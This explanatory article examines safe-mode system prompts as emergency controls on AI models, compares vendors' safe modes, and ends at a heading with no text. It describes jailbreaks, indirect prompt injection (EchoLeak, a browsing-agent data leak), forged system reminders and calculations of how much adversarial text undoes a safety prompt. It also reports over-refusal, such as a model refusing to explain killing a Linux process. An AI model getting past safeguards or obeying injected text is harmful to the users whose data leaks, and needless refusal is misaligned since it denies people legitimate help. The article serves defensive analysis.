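# Safe-mode system prompts as an emergency control on AI models: how well they work, how they are bypassed, and the alternatives

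## What a safe-mode prompt is and when it is used

A safe-mode prompt is a restrictive instruction that the operator of an AI model (the company or public body that runs the service) switches on to reduce harmful output. The operator puts it in the system prompt, the text that goes before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. It is attractive in an emergency because an operator can write and install one within minutes.

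Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, prescriptions and common medicines. Customers report that it has begun to recommend doses of a painkiller well above the safe limit, and nobody at the company knows why. The supplier may have updated the underlying model, a faulty document may have got into the database the chatbot uses to look up answers, or some customers may be manipulating it. Retraining the model would take days, and the staff would first have to find out what to correct. But they can immediately add two sentences to the system prompt telling the chatbot to give no advice on doses and to send anyone who asks to a pharmacist.

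### How the instruction reaches the model

A language model takes in text and continues it. Each time a customer sends a message, the chatbot's software puts together the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order, with markers to show who each part came from. The model processes all of this as one sequence, so the operator's instructions reach it as text, just as the customer's question does. To use *Safe Prompt*, a feature from the French AI developer Mistral, a programmer only has to turn on one setting, and the software adds a short paragraph about care and avoiding harmful content in front of the messages.

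Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues any text. Changing them takes suitable examples, computing time and a new round of tests. A new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and takes effect the next time the software assembles a conversation with it. The operator can withdraw it just as quickly.

Companies routinely change the system prompts of models already in public use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company starts every conversation in its own apps with a system prompt, which it updates periodically. In one harmless example, reported by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic added a line to the prompts of two deployed Claude models on 19 November 2025 to tell them that they need not apologise to insulting users and could insist on courtesy.

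Anthropic also notes that these updates do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. So if the pharmacies' supplier discovers a fault in its model and adds a safe-mode prompt to its own chatbot, this does not help the pharmacies' customers until the pharmacies change their prompt too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a handbook from an industry group, likewise makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and the firm that builds on it responsible for managing the prompts.

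### Jailbreaks, injections and refusals

A *jailbreak* is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its operator has forbidden. For example, a public library's chatbot might recommend novels under a system prompt that forbids it to reveal their endings. A reader jailbreaks it if they present their request as a guessing game and the chatbot reveals who the murderer is.

*Prompt injection* means putting instructions in a model's input to override those of the operator or the user. It is direct when the user types the instructions. For example, a reader might send the chatbot a fake library rule telling it to answer only in rhyme. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in a web page, an email, a document or the output of a tool the model uses. For example, a publisher might hide a line in its online catalogue telling AI assistants to praise its books, so a reader who asked for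 a neutral comparison would get a biased one.

Sources differ on whether jailbreaking is a type of prompt injection. OWASP, a software security foundation, treats it as one in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), while the Coalition for Secure AI lists the two as separate types of incident. Some cases are clearly both, since a user can try to get forbidden output by typing a false instruction.

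The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. If a tester tries two tricks on each of ten novels, and five of the twenty attempts succeed, each on a different novel, the rate is 25% by attempt and 50% by novel. Two studies that count differently can therefore report different rates even when the models they tested are equally safe.

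*Over-refusal* is the opposite error, the refusal of a legitimate request. For example, after the library tightens its rule about endings, the chatbot might also refuse to say how many pages a novel has, which the library still wants it to answer.

### Containment before the cause is known

Security teams divide their response to an incident into stages. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) adopts the stages set out by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a final review. Containment stops harm from continuing while the team investigates, and eradication removes the cause. A safe-mode prompt that staff add before they understand the fault is a containment measure.

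With AI systems, the time between containing a failure and fixing its cause is unusually long. In ordinary software, engineers reproduce the failure, find the defect in the code and patch it. In a 2026 post for security teams, Microsoft explains why this process breaks down for AI: the same prompt may produce a different output later, and bad behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's own context. An investigation may narrow the list of contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. Records can also be incomplete. The trade publication TechInformed, citing a later Microsoft playbook, reports that the company's audit logs do not hold the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to look for it in other systems. Meanwhile, the service keeps answering users, and a single gap in a safety filter can let through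 thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one.

Microsoft therefore tells responders to put containment first and to run the investigation alongside it. Its remediation has three stages:

- Within the first hour, responders reduce active harm: they block inputs already known to cause trouble, apply filters and restrict access.
- Over the next 24 hours they look for wider patterns and extend those measures to related cases, which may number in the thousands and so require automation.
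- After that they fix the problem at its source, through changes to the model, to classifiers (separate models that judge inputs or outputs) or to the system as a whole.

A more formal version, Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, allows days or weeks for the last stage. Its standard for the first stage is that an organisation should be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. A prepared safe-mode prompt can be applied well within that time.

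Yet Microsoft's examples of containment don't include a safe-mode prompt. They are a disabled feature, a content filter and throttled access, which all act from outside the model. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise lists containment measures such as disabled tools, stricter content filters, human review and a return to an earlier model. It puts system prompt updates under eradication, among the ways to eliminate a root cause. That makes sense if a badly written system prompt was the weak point, but it fits poorly with an instruction that staff add before they know the cause. OWASP mentions system prompts under containment, but only as something to protect from exposure. The one explicit "safe mode" is in a blog playbook from Petronella Technology Group, a security firm, which advises responders to test safer prompts in the background and, if they prove stable, to extend the safe mode to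 a subset. As a vendor's advice, it carries less weight than the other handbooks.

Operators may use prompts this way more often than public records show. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 to curb a faulty model update. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classified the responses that news articles reported for 9,705 incident entries, and found restrictions on systems and features common enough to need their own category. But it cautions that engineering fixes mostly stay in internal records. An overnight edit to a system prompt is likely to go unreported for the same reason.

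Changing a system prompt in a hurry can destroy evidence that investigators need. DZone, a site for software developers, describes a hypothetical financial assistant that has been advising customers on how to dodge fees. The engineers quickly rewrite the system prompt and delete the logs, so the company cannot answer when regulators ask what the assistant told people. Real systems carry the same risk, because nobody can reconstruct a reply without the system prompt that was in force at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore asks operators to keep every version of the prompt and to take forensic copies before they start containing an incident. Microsoft also recommends a watch period after each stage, with tests under varied conditions, because a model that behaves well once after a change may not do so the next time.

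### Three situations

Whether a safe-mode prompt works depends heavily on who is at the other end of the conversation.

Sometimes a model misinforms an ordinary user who only wants a correct answer. According to OWASP, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a policy on bereavement fares without anyone attacking the system, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the misled passenger. In such cases, a safe-mode prompt only has to overcome the model's own tendencies. The pharmacy customer who asks about a painkiller and is told that a pharmacist can help will probably go and find one rather than try to bypass the prompt.

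A determined user wants the forbidden output, treats a refusal as an obstacle, and can rephrase the request as often as the service allows. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, hostile users fed it extremist material until it produced hateful posts, and the company shut it down within 24 hours. Tay learned from its users, which makes it a poor model of today's chatbots, but persistence can still get past a refusal. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a US watchdog obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their initial refusals.

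In the remaining situation, a third party, rather than the user or the operator, plants instructions in something the model will read. The danger is greatest with agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. OWASP describes two cases, both of which security researchers found before any known victim did. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, would have let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email, even if the recipient clicked nothing. In a demonstration against OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, hidden text on a web page led the agent to pass a user's private details to an outside site. A safe-mode prompt about harmful topics may do nothing to stop such an attack, because the agent can leak data without writing anything offensive.

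*Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's presentation from Google's Trust & Safety team, similarly divides incidents into unsafe model output, harm that people do using a model, and cyber incidents involving AI, such as prompt injection. Responders cannot always tell in the first hour which kind they face. The pharmacies' staff, for example, cannot tell from a handful of complaints whether the cause is a bad update or a poisoned document. Each research result, however, comes from a single situation, and success with ordinary users is weak evidence about the other two.

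### Two tests of an emergency control

An operator in the pharmacies' position needs to know how much harm a control prevents while it is on, and how much legitimate use it disrupts.

Suppose that 10,000 customers a day use the chatbot, all with honest questions, and that 40 of them receive a dangerous answer. Suppose also that the safe-mode prompt cuts that number to 4, a 90% reduction, but raises the share of customers who are refused an answer from 1% to 6%. Each day, 36 fewer customers would get a dangerous answer and 500 more would get no answer. Most operators would accept this if the dangerous answers could lead to overdoses, but not if the errors were only wrong opening hours. A single refusal can also count as both a prevented harm and a lost answer, since a customer who asked for the safe dose and was refused has avoided harm but still lacks the information. For determined users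 and planted instructions, the attack success rate replaces the share of dangerous answers, but operators still have to weigh the reduction against the additional refusals.

Microsoft's guidance on safety system messages, which are system prompts of this protective sort, covers both kinds of failure. If a message is too broad or too strict, Microsoft advises developers to remove needless constraints and spell out what help the model may give. If unsafe content still appears, because the message is too narrow or because users' prompts override it, the company recommends firmer boundaries and an added content filter. These remedies work in opposite directions, and someone who drafts an instruction in the first hour, with no clear idea of the fault, has little basis for choosing between them. The Japan AI Safety Institute predicts excessive countermeasures in such cases, where an organisation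 can control a system but cannot observe what is going wrong in it.

A control works only while it is on, so a weaker one that starts early can prevent harm that would occur before a stronger one is ready. Suppose a chatbot gives ten dangerous answers an hour. If a safe-mode prompt goes live after ten minutes and stops 60% of them, the chatbot still gives about 97 in the first day. A rollback, which returns the model or its configuration to an earlier version, might stop 95% but take six hours to arrange, so the total would be 69. If the operator uses the prompt until the rollback is ready, the total is 34.

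## The safe modes that AI companies have offered

Several AI companies have written safety prompts and either built them into their own products or offered them to the firms that build on their models. The prompts are similar, but the companies apply them differently. Some are included at the start of every conversation, while others stay off until the operator changes a setting. Anthropic also uses detectors that add a restriction only to conversations that look dangerous.

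### Always on

Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in July 2023 with a default system prompt, which *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reproduces. The prompt instructs the model to answer as helpfully as possible "while being safe", to exclude "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content", and to keep a positive and socially unbiased tone. A second paragraph instructs it to point out when a question makes no sense and not to share false information.

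The prompt made the models refuse harmless questions. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) asked a Llama 2 model how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model answered correctly without the default prompt, but with it refused on the grounds that harming or terminating processes is unethical.

Meta soon stopped recommending the prompt as a default, explaining in a notice on the *Llama 2* code page that it wanted to reduce false refusals, which can come from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". It kept the text only as an example for developers who wanted to experiment. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) report in *XSTest*, a study of needless refusals, that Meta acted in response to their early draft and other criticism. Meta seems to have given up little protection against direct unsafe requests. When Röttger and colleagues put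 200 unsafe questions to the largest Llama 2 chat model, it fully complied with none of them, with or without the prompt, because its training had already taught it to refuse them.

Anthropic's always-on prompt is far more specific. The version for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic dates to 16 April 2026, runs to thousands of words. It allows Claude to discuss "virtually any topic factually and objectively" but sets separate limits for particular harms. For example, Claude should not give technical details that could help someone make a weapon, whatever reason the user offers, and should not give exact nutrition targets to a user who shows signs of an eating disorder. Rules like these leave more room for legitimate questions than a general warning does, but whoever writes them has to know which harms to cover.

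Anthropic can apparently add such rules quickly when a new problem appears. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for two successive versions of a Claude model. The newer one has a long section against reproducing lyrics, even if the user pastes them in line by line and claims to have written the song. Anthropic added it within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence.

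The new prompt also forbids drawing well-known characters. Willison tried an example from the prompt itself, a request for a child's birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offered a skateboarding axolotl instead. An always-on rule applies to every user for as long as it stays in the prompt, including parents who pose no threat to copyright.

### Switched on by the operator

Mistral's safety prompt began as a response to a report of harmful output. Röttger and colleagues tested Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model released in September 2023, and sent the company examples of its unsafe answers. Shortly afterwards, Mistral added a release note saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and created a guarded version by adding a system prompt. The company's paper on the model, published that October, already includes the prompt. Of the products described here, this one was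 developed in the way most like an emergency response, because outsiders reported a problem and the company had a restrictive prompt ready within weeks, without retraining the model.

The prompt is four sentences long. Three are general requests for care, usefulness and fairness, and the other reads "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". The prompt doesn't name any topics or specify what the model should do instead of answering. If the pharmacy chain used it, the ban on harmful content would help only if the model could recognise that a dose was too high, which may be what it is failing to do.

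Mistral AI's documentation initially gave the wrong name, *safe_mode*, for *safe_prompt*, the setting that turns the safety prompt on. The company corrected the name in January 2024, according to its *Changelog*, and announced on the same day that its API would now reject settings it did not recognise instead of silently ignoring them. A programmer who had copied the wrong name would therefore have had no safety prompt and seen no error message. An operator who turns on a safe mode in an emergency should send a few test requests to confirm that it is working.

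Mistral now marks *safe_prompt* as deprecated, meaning that it advises programmers to stop using it. The notice is undated, and Mistral's changelog has no entry for the decision. According to the changelog, Mistral introduced the recommended replacement, Custom Guardrails, on 12 March 2026, so the notice in its present form is probably no older than that. Mistral gives as its reason that the replacement offers "more control over moderation categories and thresholds", and does not suggest that the prompt had failed.

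Custom Guardrails is a filter rather than an instruction. According to Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a separate model scores each request in categories such as violence, self-harm and health. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the service blocks any request that exceeds one before it reaches the main model. The pharmacies could set a low threshold for health, which includes attempts to get tailored medical advice, but that would also block many legitimate questions about medicines. The filter checks only what users send, so it would miss a dangerous dose in the reply to a question that had passed.

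The change fits a longer shift at the company. Mistral called system-level guardrails "critical" when it announced its first moderation service in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024). In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a classifier that judges text and images against a policy written in ordinary language, according to Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* (2026). The developer supplies the policy when the classifier runs, so an operator could write a new rule about as fast as a new system prompt, but a separate model would apply the rule.

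Since August 2024, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, has offered its customers a choice of two instructions, which it calls Safety Modes. The default is CONTEXTUAL, and the more restrictive mode is STRICT. Cohere argues in *Command models get an August refresh* (2024) that what counts as safe depends on where a model is used, and that customers often struggle to define it themselves.

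Cohere's current documentation, *Safety Modes*, prints the instructions for its STRICT and CONTEXTUAL modes. Both tell the model to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. Under STRICT, the model must also reject requests for content related to violence, hate, misinformation or sex "to any amount". Under CONTEXTUAL, it may provide information and creative writing about these subjects, but nothing that "could directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes". STRICT also forbids profanity and instructions for illegal or regulated activities.

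A model in STRICT mode therefore mainly has to recognise a topic, while a model in CONTEXTUAL mode has to judge what might follow from its answer. Recognising a topic is easier, but it leads the model to refuse more innocent requests. In Cohere's example, a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the plague. In CONTEXTUAL mode, the model describes the disease and how fleas carried by rats spread it. In STRICT mode, it declines to give such details, saying they may cause distress.

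An older version of the STRICT instruction told the model to explain its limitations and refer users to a professional if they asked for medical, legal or financial advice. That rule would have suited the pharmacies, but the version for newer models leaves it out. If the pharmacies' staff turned on STRICT today, the chatbot would avoid violence and swearing but might go on recommending the same doses. A ready-made mode covers the harms it was written for, so an operator with a different problem has to write a different instruction.

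Cohere applies CONTEXTUAL to any request that includes tools or documents, whichever mode the operator has selected. Agents therefore cannot run in STRICT, and neither can a chatbot like the pharmacies' if it passes the material it looks up to the model as documents. Cohere also warns that it has not optimised the modes for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on, and it advises customers to monitor the model closely in sensitive uses.

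In every mode, Cohere's models have built-in safeguards against what the company calls core harms, such as content that endangers children. Customers cannot adjust these safeguards. With older models, customers could turn Safety Modes off, but Cohere removed that option with Command R7B in late 2024.

Google offers its cloud customers advice and sample texts instead of a switch. The main sample in Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* lists twelve kinds of content to avoid, including hate speech and detailed accounts of death and tragedy, and gives the model a polite sentence to use when it refuses. Another sample, for an online shop, also lists the topics the chatbot may discuss: the brand, its products, shipping and returns. A list of permitted topics is useful when the cause of a fault is still unknown. The pharmacies' staff could limit their chatbot to opening hours and prescription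 collection without knowing why its advice on painkillers had gone wrong.

### Triggered by a detector

Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude to look for specific kinds of misuse during conversations. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. The company calls this *response steering*. In a narrow set of cases, the system can stop Claude from responding at all. Anthropic also lists changing the system prompts of deployed models as a possible response when its checks find harmful output, so it treats manual prompt changes as a safety measure too.

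In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic lists six reminders, such as *cyber_warning* and *ethics_reminder*, that it may send automatically when a message triggers a classifier or meets some other condition. At least one of them, for long conversations, goes at the end of the user's message rather than in the system prompt, so users can forge a reminder by typing text that looks like one. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that genuine reminders never reduce its restrictions, and that it should be wary of text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic and encourages it to act against its values. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder can make it stricter but not more permissive.

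A triggered prompt is attractive mainly because most users never encounter it. If the pharmacies add a restriction to their system prompt, it applies to all 10,000 customers a day, including those who only want to know when a branch closes. With a good detector, the restriction would apply only to customers who ask about doses.

But the detector and the instruction both have to work. If the detector caught 90% of the conversations that would lead to a dangerous answer, and the added instruction prevented that answer in 90% of those, the system would prevent 81% of dangerous answers. Adding the same instruction to every conversation would prevent 90%.

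The detector also has to match the problem, since one built to spot malware will not flag a question about painkillers. Some of Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that work from a prompt, without special training. A company could set one up fairly quickly once its staff knew what kind of conversation to look for.

### What the companies report about results

Product documentation is good evidence of how a safe mode is designed, where it applies and what it is for. For example, Cohere's documentation is enough to establish that its STRICT mode is unavailable with documents. But documentation is poor evidence of how much harm a mode prevents. To measure that, a tester has to send the same requests with and without the prompt and count the harmful answers and the needless refusals.

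Mistral makes the strongest claim, that with the safety prompt on, its models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts supplied by the community. It does not say how many prompts it used, when it ran the test or which models it tested. The claim may come from the 2023 paper, in which Jiang and colleagues report that Mistral 7B Instruct declined all 175 unsafe prompts. If so, it concerns a small model that Mistral has long since replaced, but the sample code beside the claim turns on the safety prompt for the company's latest large model.

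Even after a perfect score on 175 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.7%, by a common statistical rule of thumb (3/*n* for a test of *n* cases with no failures). The rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what users will send, which a hand-compiled list is not. The perfect score did not carry over to a new set of questions. When Röttger and colleagues gave the same model and prompt their own 200 unsafe questions, it fully refused 87.5% of them and fully complied with seven, some of which asked for help with theft or fraud. The prompt still made a large difference, since the model had fully refused only 23.5% without it.

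The same prompt also made the model's ordinary answers slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues measured this with MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores a chatbot's answers out of ten. The model's average score fell from 6.84 to 6.58 with Mistral's prompt and to 6.38 with Llama 2's longer prompt. Both drops are small but larger than the variation between repeated runs, and they are in addition to any increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

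*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, describes a test designed to catch both kinds of error. Each mode has one set of requests that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. A mode's accuracy is the average of the two scores, so a model that refused everything would get only 50%. Cohere reports that, in both modes, any model in its comparison that beat Command A on one set did worse on the other.

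This supports the claim that Command A follows both instructions fairly well, but Cohere wrote the requests itself and chose different competitors for each mode. In a separate test with no system prompt, Command A responded safely to 70.4% of risky requests, averaged over five categories. That test used different requests, so a customer cannot compare the two results to work out how much safer each mode makes the model. The results are also weak evidence of how well an instruction that an operator writes overnight would work, since Cohere had time to train and adjust its model with these two modes in mind.

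Anthropic gives no success rate for response steering, and outsiders cannot see all the text involved. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Claude about a tool for ending abusive conversations, Claude gave him detailed rules that are not in the published prompt. Claude said they came from further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is not reliable by itself, but this one fits what Anthropic discloses.

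Google Cloud states that, in its own testing, well-written system instructions are "often more effective than safety filters at generating safe outputs". It gives no figures and does not describe the situations in which this was true. The claim is plausible for ordinary users, because an instruction can lead the model to a safe and useful answer, while a filter can only block a bad one.

On the same page, Google calls filters the "barrier against motivated attack" but suggests that instructions can either supplement or replace them. A company that replaced its filters with instructions might see fewer bad answers to ordinary questions, but it would lose the protection that Google recommends against people who deliberately seek bad answers.

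## Theory: why an instruction changes behaviour without guaranteeing it

A safe-mode prompt changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers, often by a lot, but other text in the conversation can change them back. Google's view of filters as the barrier against motivated attackers therefore makes sense.

### How the instruction takes effect

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next one, given all the text so far, and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacies' chatbot how many painkillers they can take in a day. Without a safe-mode prompt, the model will probably answer with a number. A system prompt that forbids advice on doses makes a number less likely and a referral to a pharmacist more likely.

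An instruction changes a model's behaviour partly because the model has learned to imitate ordinary writing, in which a text that opens with a rule usually follows it. Developers strengthen this effect by training the model on conversations that begin with system text and rewarding answers that comply, which adjusts the weights so that system text has more influence. But neither stage of training installs a rule that the software enforces. The model has a tendency to comply that is strong but varies with the model, the wording and the rest of the conversation.

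*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what a safety prompt changes inside a model. It tested whether the prompt helps the model recognise harmful requests, or whether the model already recognises them and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, paired by verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight small open models, with and without safety prompts, and recorded each model's internal state (a long list of numbers) just before it answered.

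The harmful and harmless questions already formed separate clusters without a safety prompt. Adding one moved both kinds of question in similar directions, towards the region where the models tended to refuse, without noticeably separating them further. This fits the needless refusals seen with Llama 2's default prompt, which raised the Llama 2 model's refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%, although the model had complied with none of the harmful ones to begin with. OpenChat 3.5, a less protected model, gained much more, with its compliance with harmful questions falling from 67% to 12%.

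The prompt's wording also mattered. An early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a prompt, 55% with a shortened version of Llama 2's prompt and 20% with the full version. These models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Zheng and colleagues also found a way to push harmful and harmless questions in opposite directions, by optimising the prompt as a set of numbers instead of words. But this requires access to the model's internals and a round of training, which an operator is unlikely to manage in the first hour of an incident.

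### One channel for rules and everything else

The operator's rule and the customer's message reach the model as one sequence, so the same layers process both. The markers that show who wrote what are also part of that sequence, and the model learned what they mean only from examples.

Conventional software can separate commands from data more reliably than a language model can. If a customer types a command into the name field, a well-built database stores it as text and doesn't run it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, including those from untrusted sources.

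*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that no mechanism inside the shared processing of such models can guarantee that instructions and data stay separate. The proof assumes that the model's weights do not happen to cancel out every adversarial change to the input. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that a model whose weights did so would not respond to its users at all. The proof rules out perfect prevention, but not defences that reduce the risk.

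An operator might instead try to clean up each message before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that, under mathematical assumptions that include a form of continuity, a filter that leaves safe messages unchanged must also leave at least one borderline message unchanged.

Some current models do not treat all text alike. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a common diagnosis that models "lack any mechanism to distinguish instructions from data", which is too strong for these models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in a data format and answering in plain prose, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Every model followed the rules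 at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

To isolate the effect of the system prompt, the researchers also put both rules in the user's message and counted how often each model followed the first one. Moving that rule into the system prompt raised this rate by 45 percentage points in the largest Gemma 4 model, barely changed it in two models, and lowered it in three, by up to 29 points. One of the two models that barely changed, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate place for system text, so the software merges it into the user's message. In such a model, a safe-mode prompt may carry no more authority than a customer's request.

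Even a model that follows the user over the system prompt may represent the conflict internally. In Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system prompt least often of the models tested, a simple statistical test of the model's internal state predicted with 97% accuracy which rule it would follow, compared with 80% from the type of conflict and the phrasing alone. Directly altering the internal state on four of the conflicts raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. All the rules concerned format, wording or style, so the results may not carry over to safety rules.

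### How much text it takes to undo good behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about what an attacker can achieve through text alone. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

*P* = *α P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

*P* is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are its probabilities under the bad and good sources, and *α* is the weight of the bad source before anyone types anything. Each new sentence changes the weights. A sentence more typical of the bad source than the good one increases the bad source's weight and its influence over what the model writes next.

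The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- *α* is greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it.
- The bad source behaves badly on average, whatever text comes before.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. However long the text gets, another sentence from the bad source provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence, *β*, that the bad source wrote it.

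If these hold, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad source in its next sentence. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences, where *ε* is the remaining gap in behaviour:

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

The limit depends on the logarithm of *α*. If better training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the limit grows by a fixed number of sentences, log 1,000 divided by *β*, rather than a thousandfold.

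A second theorem covers a safety prompt placed before the conversation. Under further assumptions, including that the prompt is typical of text from the good source, an attack still exists with high probability, and the attack length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the length of the safety prompt. For a Llama 2 model, Wolf and colleagues estimated that this length increases by about one and a half sentences for each sentence of safety prompt, plus some smaller terms.

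This does not mean that longer prompts provide security, because the theorems give lengths that are sufficient for an attack, and a shorter attack may also work. In the team's own experiment, a safety prompt delayed the model's bad behaviour by only about one sentence. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the researchers used text from a copy they had trained to behave badly.

The result for conversations is a little more encouraging, although the attack still exists. When the model refuses a request, the refusal becomes part of the text and adds weight to the good source. A user who starts with a short, blunt request may therefore need more text in total than one who makes the whole case at once.

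### A worked example

The effect of a safety prompt is easier to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose the odds of a harmful answer are 1 to 1,000, and a safety prompt divides them by 100, to 1 to 100,000. If 10,000 honest customers use the chatbot each day, harmful answers fall from about ten a day to about one every ten days.

Now suppose that an attacker writes sentences that each multiply the odds by four:

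| Adversarial sentences | Odds of harm without the safety prompt | Odds of harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 to 3.9 | 1 to 391 |
| 5 | 1.02 to 1 | 1 to 98 |
| 8 | 66 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 9 | 262 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

The attacker reaches even odds after five sentences without the safety prompt and nine with it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the attacker needs log 1,000 / log 4, or 4.98 sentences, without the prompt and log 100,000 / log 4, or 8.3, with it, which round up to five and nine. The prompt prevents 99% of the harm to honest customers, but an attacker needs only four more sentences to reach even odds.

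The calculation is simple because it assumes that every sentence has the same effect, whatever came before, and that the attacker can keep finding such sentences. It also assumes that the safety prompt lowers the starting odds but does not weaken the effect of the attacker's sentences. Wolf and colleagues need the effect to be constant only on average, but the evidence must still keep accumulating. If each sentence had half the effect of the previous one on the logarithmic scale, all the attacker's sentences together could multiply the odds by at most 16, raising them from 1 to 1,000 to no more than 16 to 1,000.

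A second impossibility result does not need the assumption about accumulating sentences. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a request into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and the query around it, and let the attacker change only the query. They prove that this attacker can still succeed after safety training if harmful answers remain among those the model can produce. Wolf and colleagues make much the same assumption when they set *α* above zero. Neither proof would apply to a model that had completely lost the harmful behaviour.

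### Training a model to rank its instructions

The main reply to these arguments is that training can make a model give more weight to system text and less to user text. In the worked example, if training reduced the effect of each adversarial sentence from a factor of 4 to 1.5, an attacker facing the safety prompt would need 29 sentences instead of nine.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training a model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*. The operator's system text ranks above the user's message, which ranks above anything the model reads on a website or receives from a tool. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. Otherwise it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

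The training data contained two kinds of example. The first kind split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into compatible instructions at different levels, and the model learned to give the answer that the whole request would have produced. The second kind contained conflicting instructions, and the model learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For example, if a pharmacy customer wrote that head office had lifted the ban on dose advice, the model should answer as if the customer had not written that.

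Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way, and its resistance improved on every main test, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training included no jailbreaks. They also tried describing the hierarchy in a system prompt and telling the model to disregard attempts to override it. Training worked far better, although combining the two sometimes gave the best results. An operator therefore cannot make up for missing training by adding a sentence that claims priority. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

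OpenAI later applied the idea to a much newer model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a program could check, such as never revealing a PIN, while another model kept revising its messages to make GPT-5-Mini break them. The researchers then tested it on difficult conversations about safety, with a safety policy in the system prompt. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. The trained model was also safer than the original when both had the same policy, so a given safe-mode prompt should work better in a model with this training.

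The choice of training examples mattered a lot. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, the model's average helpfulness score on the safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. The full training slightly lowered the model's score for ordinary chat. It also did not remove the weakness entirely, since an attacking model trained against the finished version gradually succeeded more often.

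### Where current models still fail

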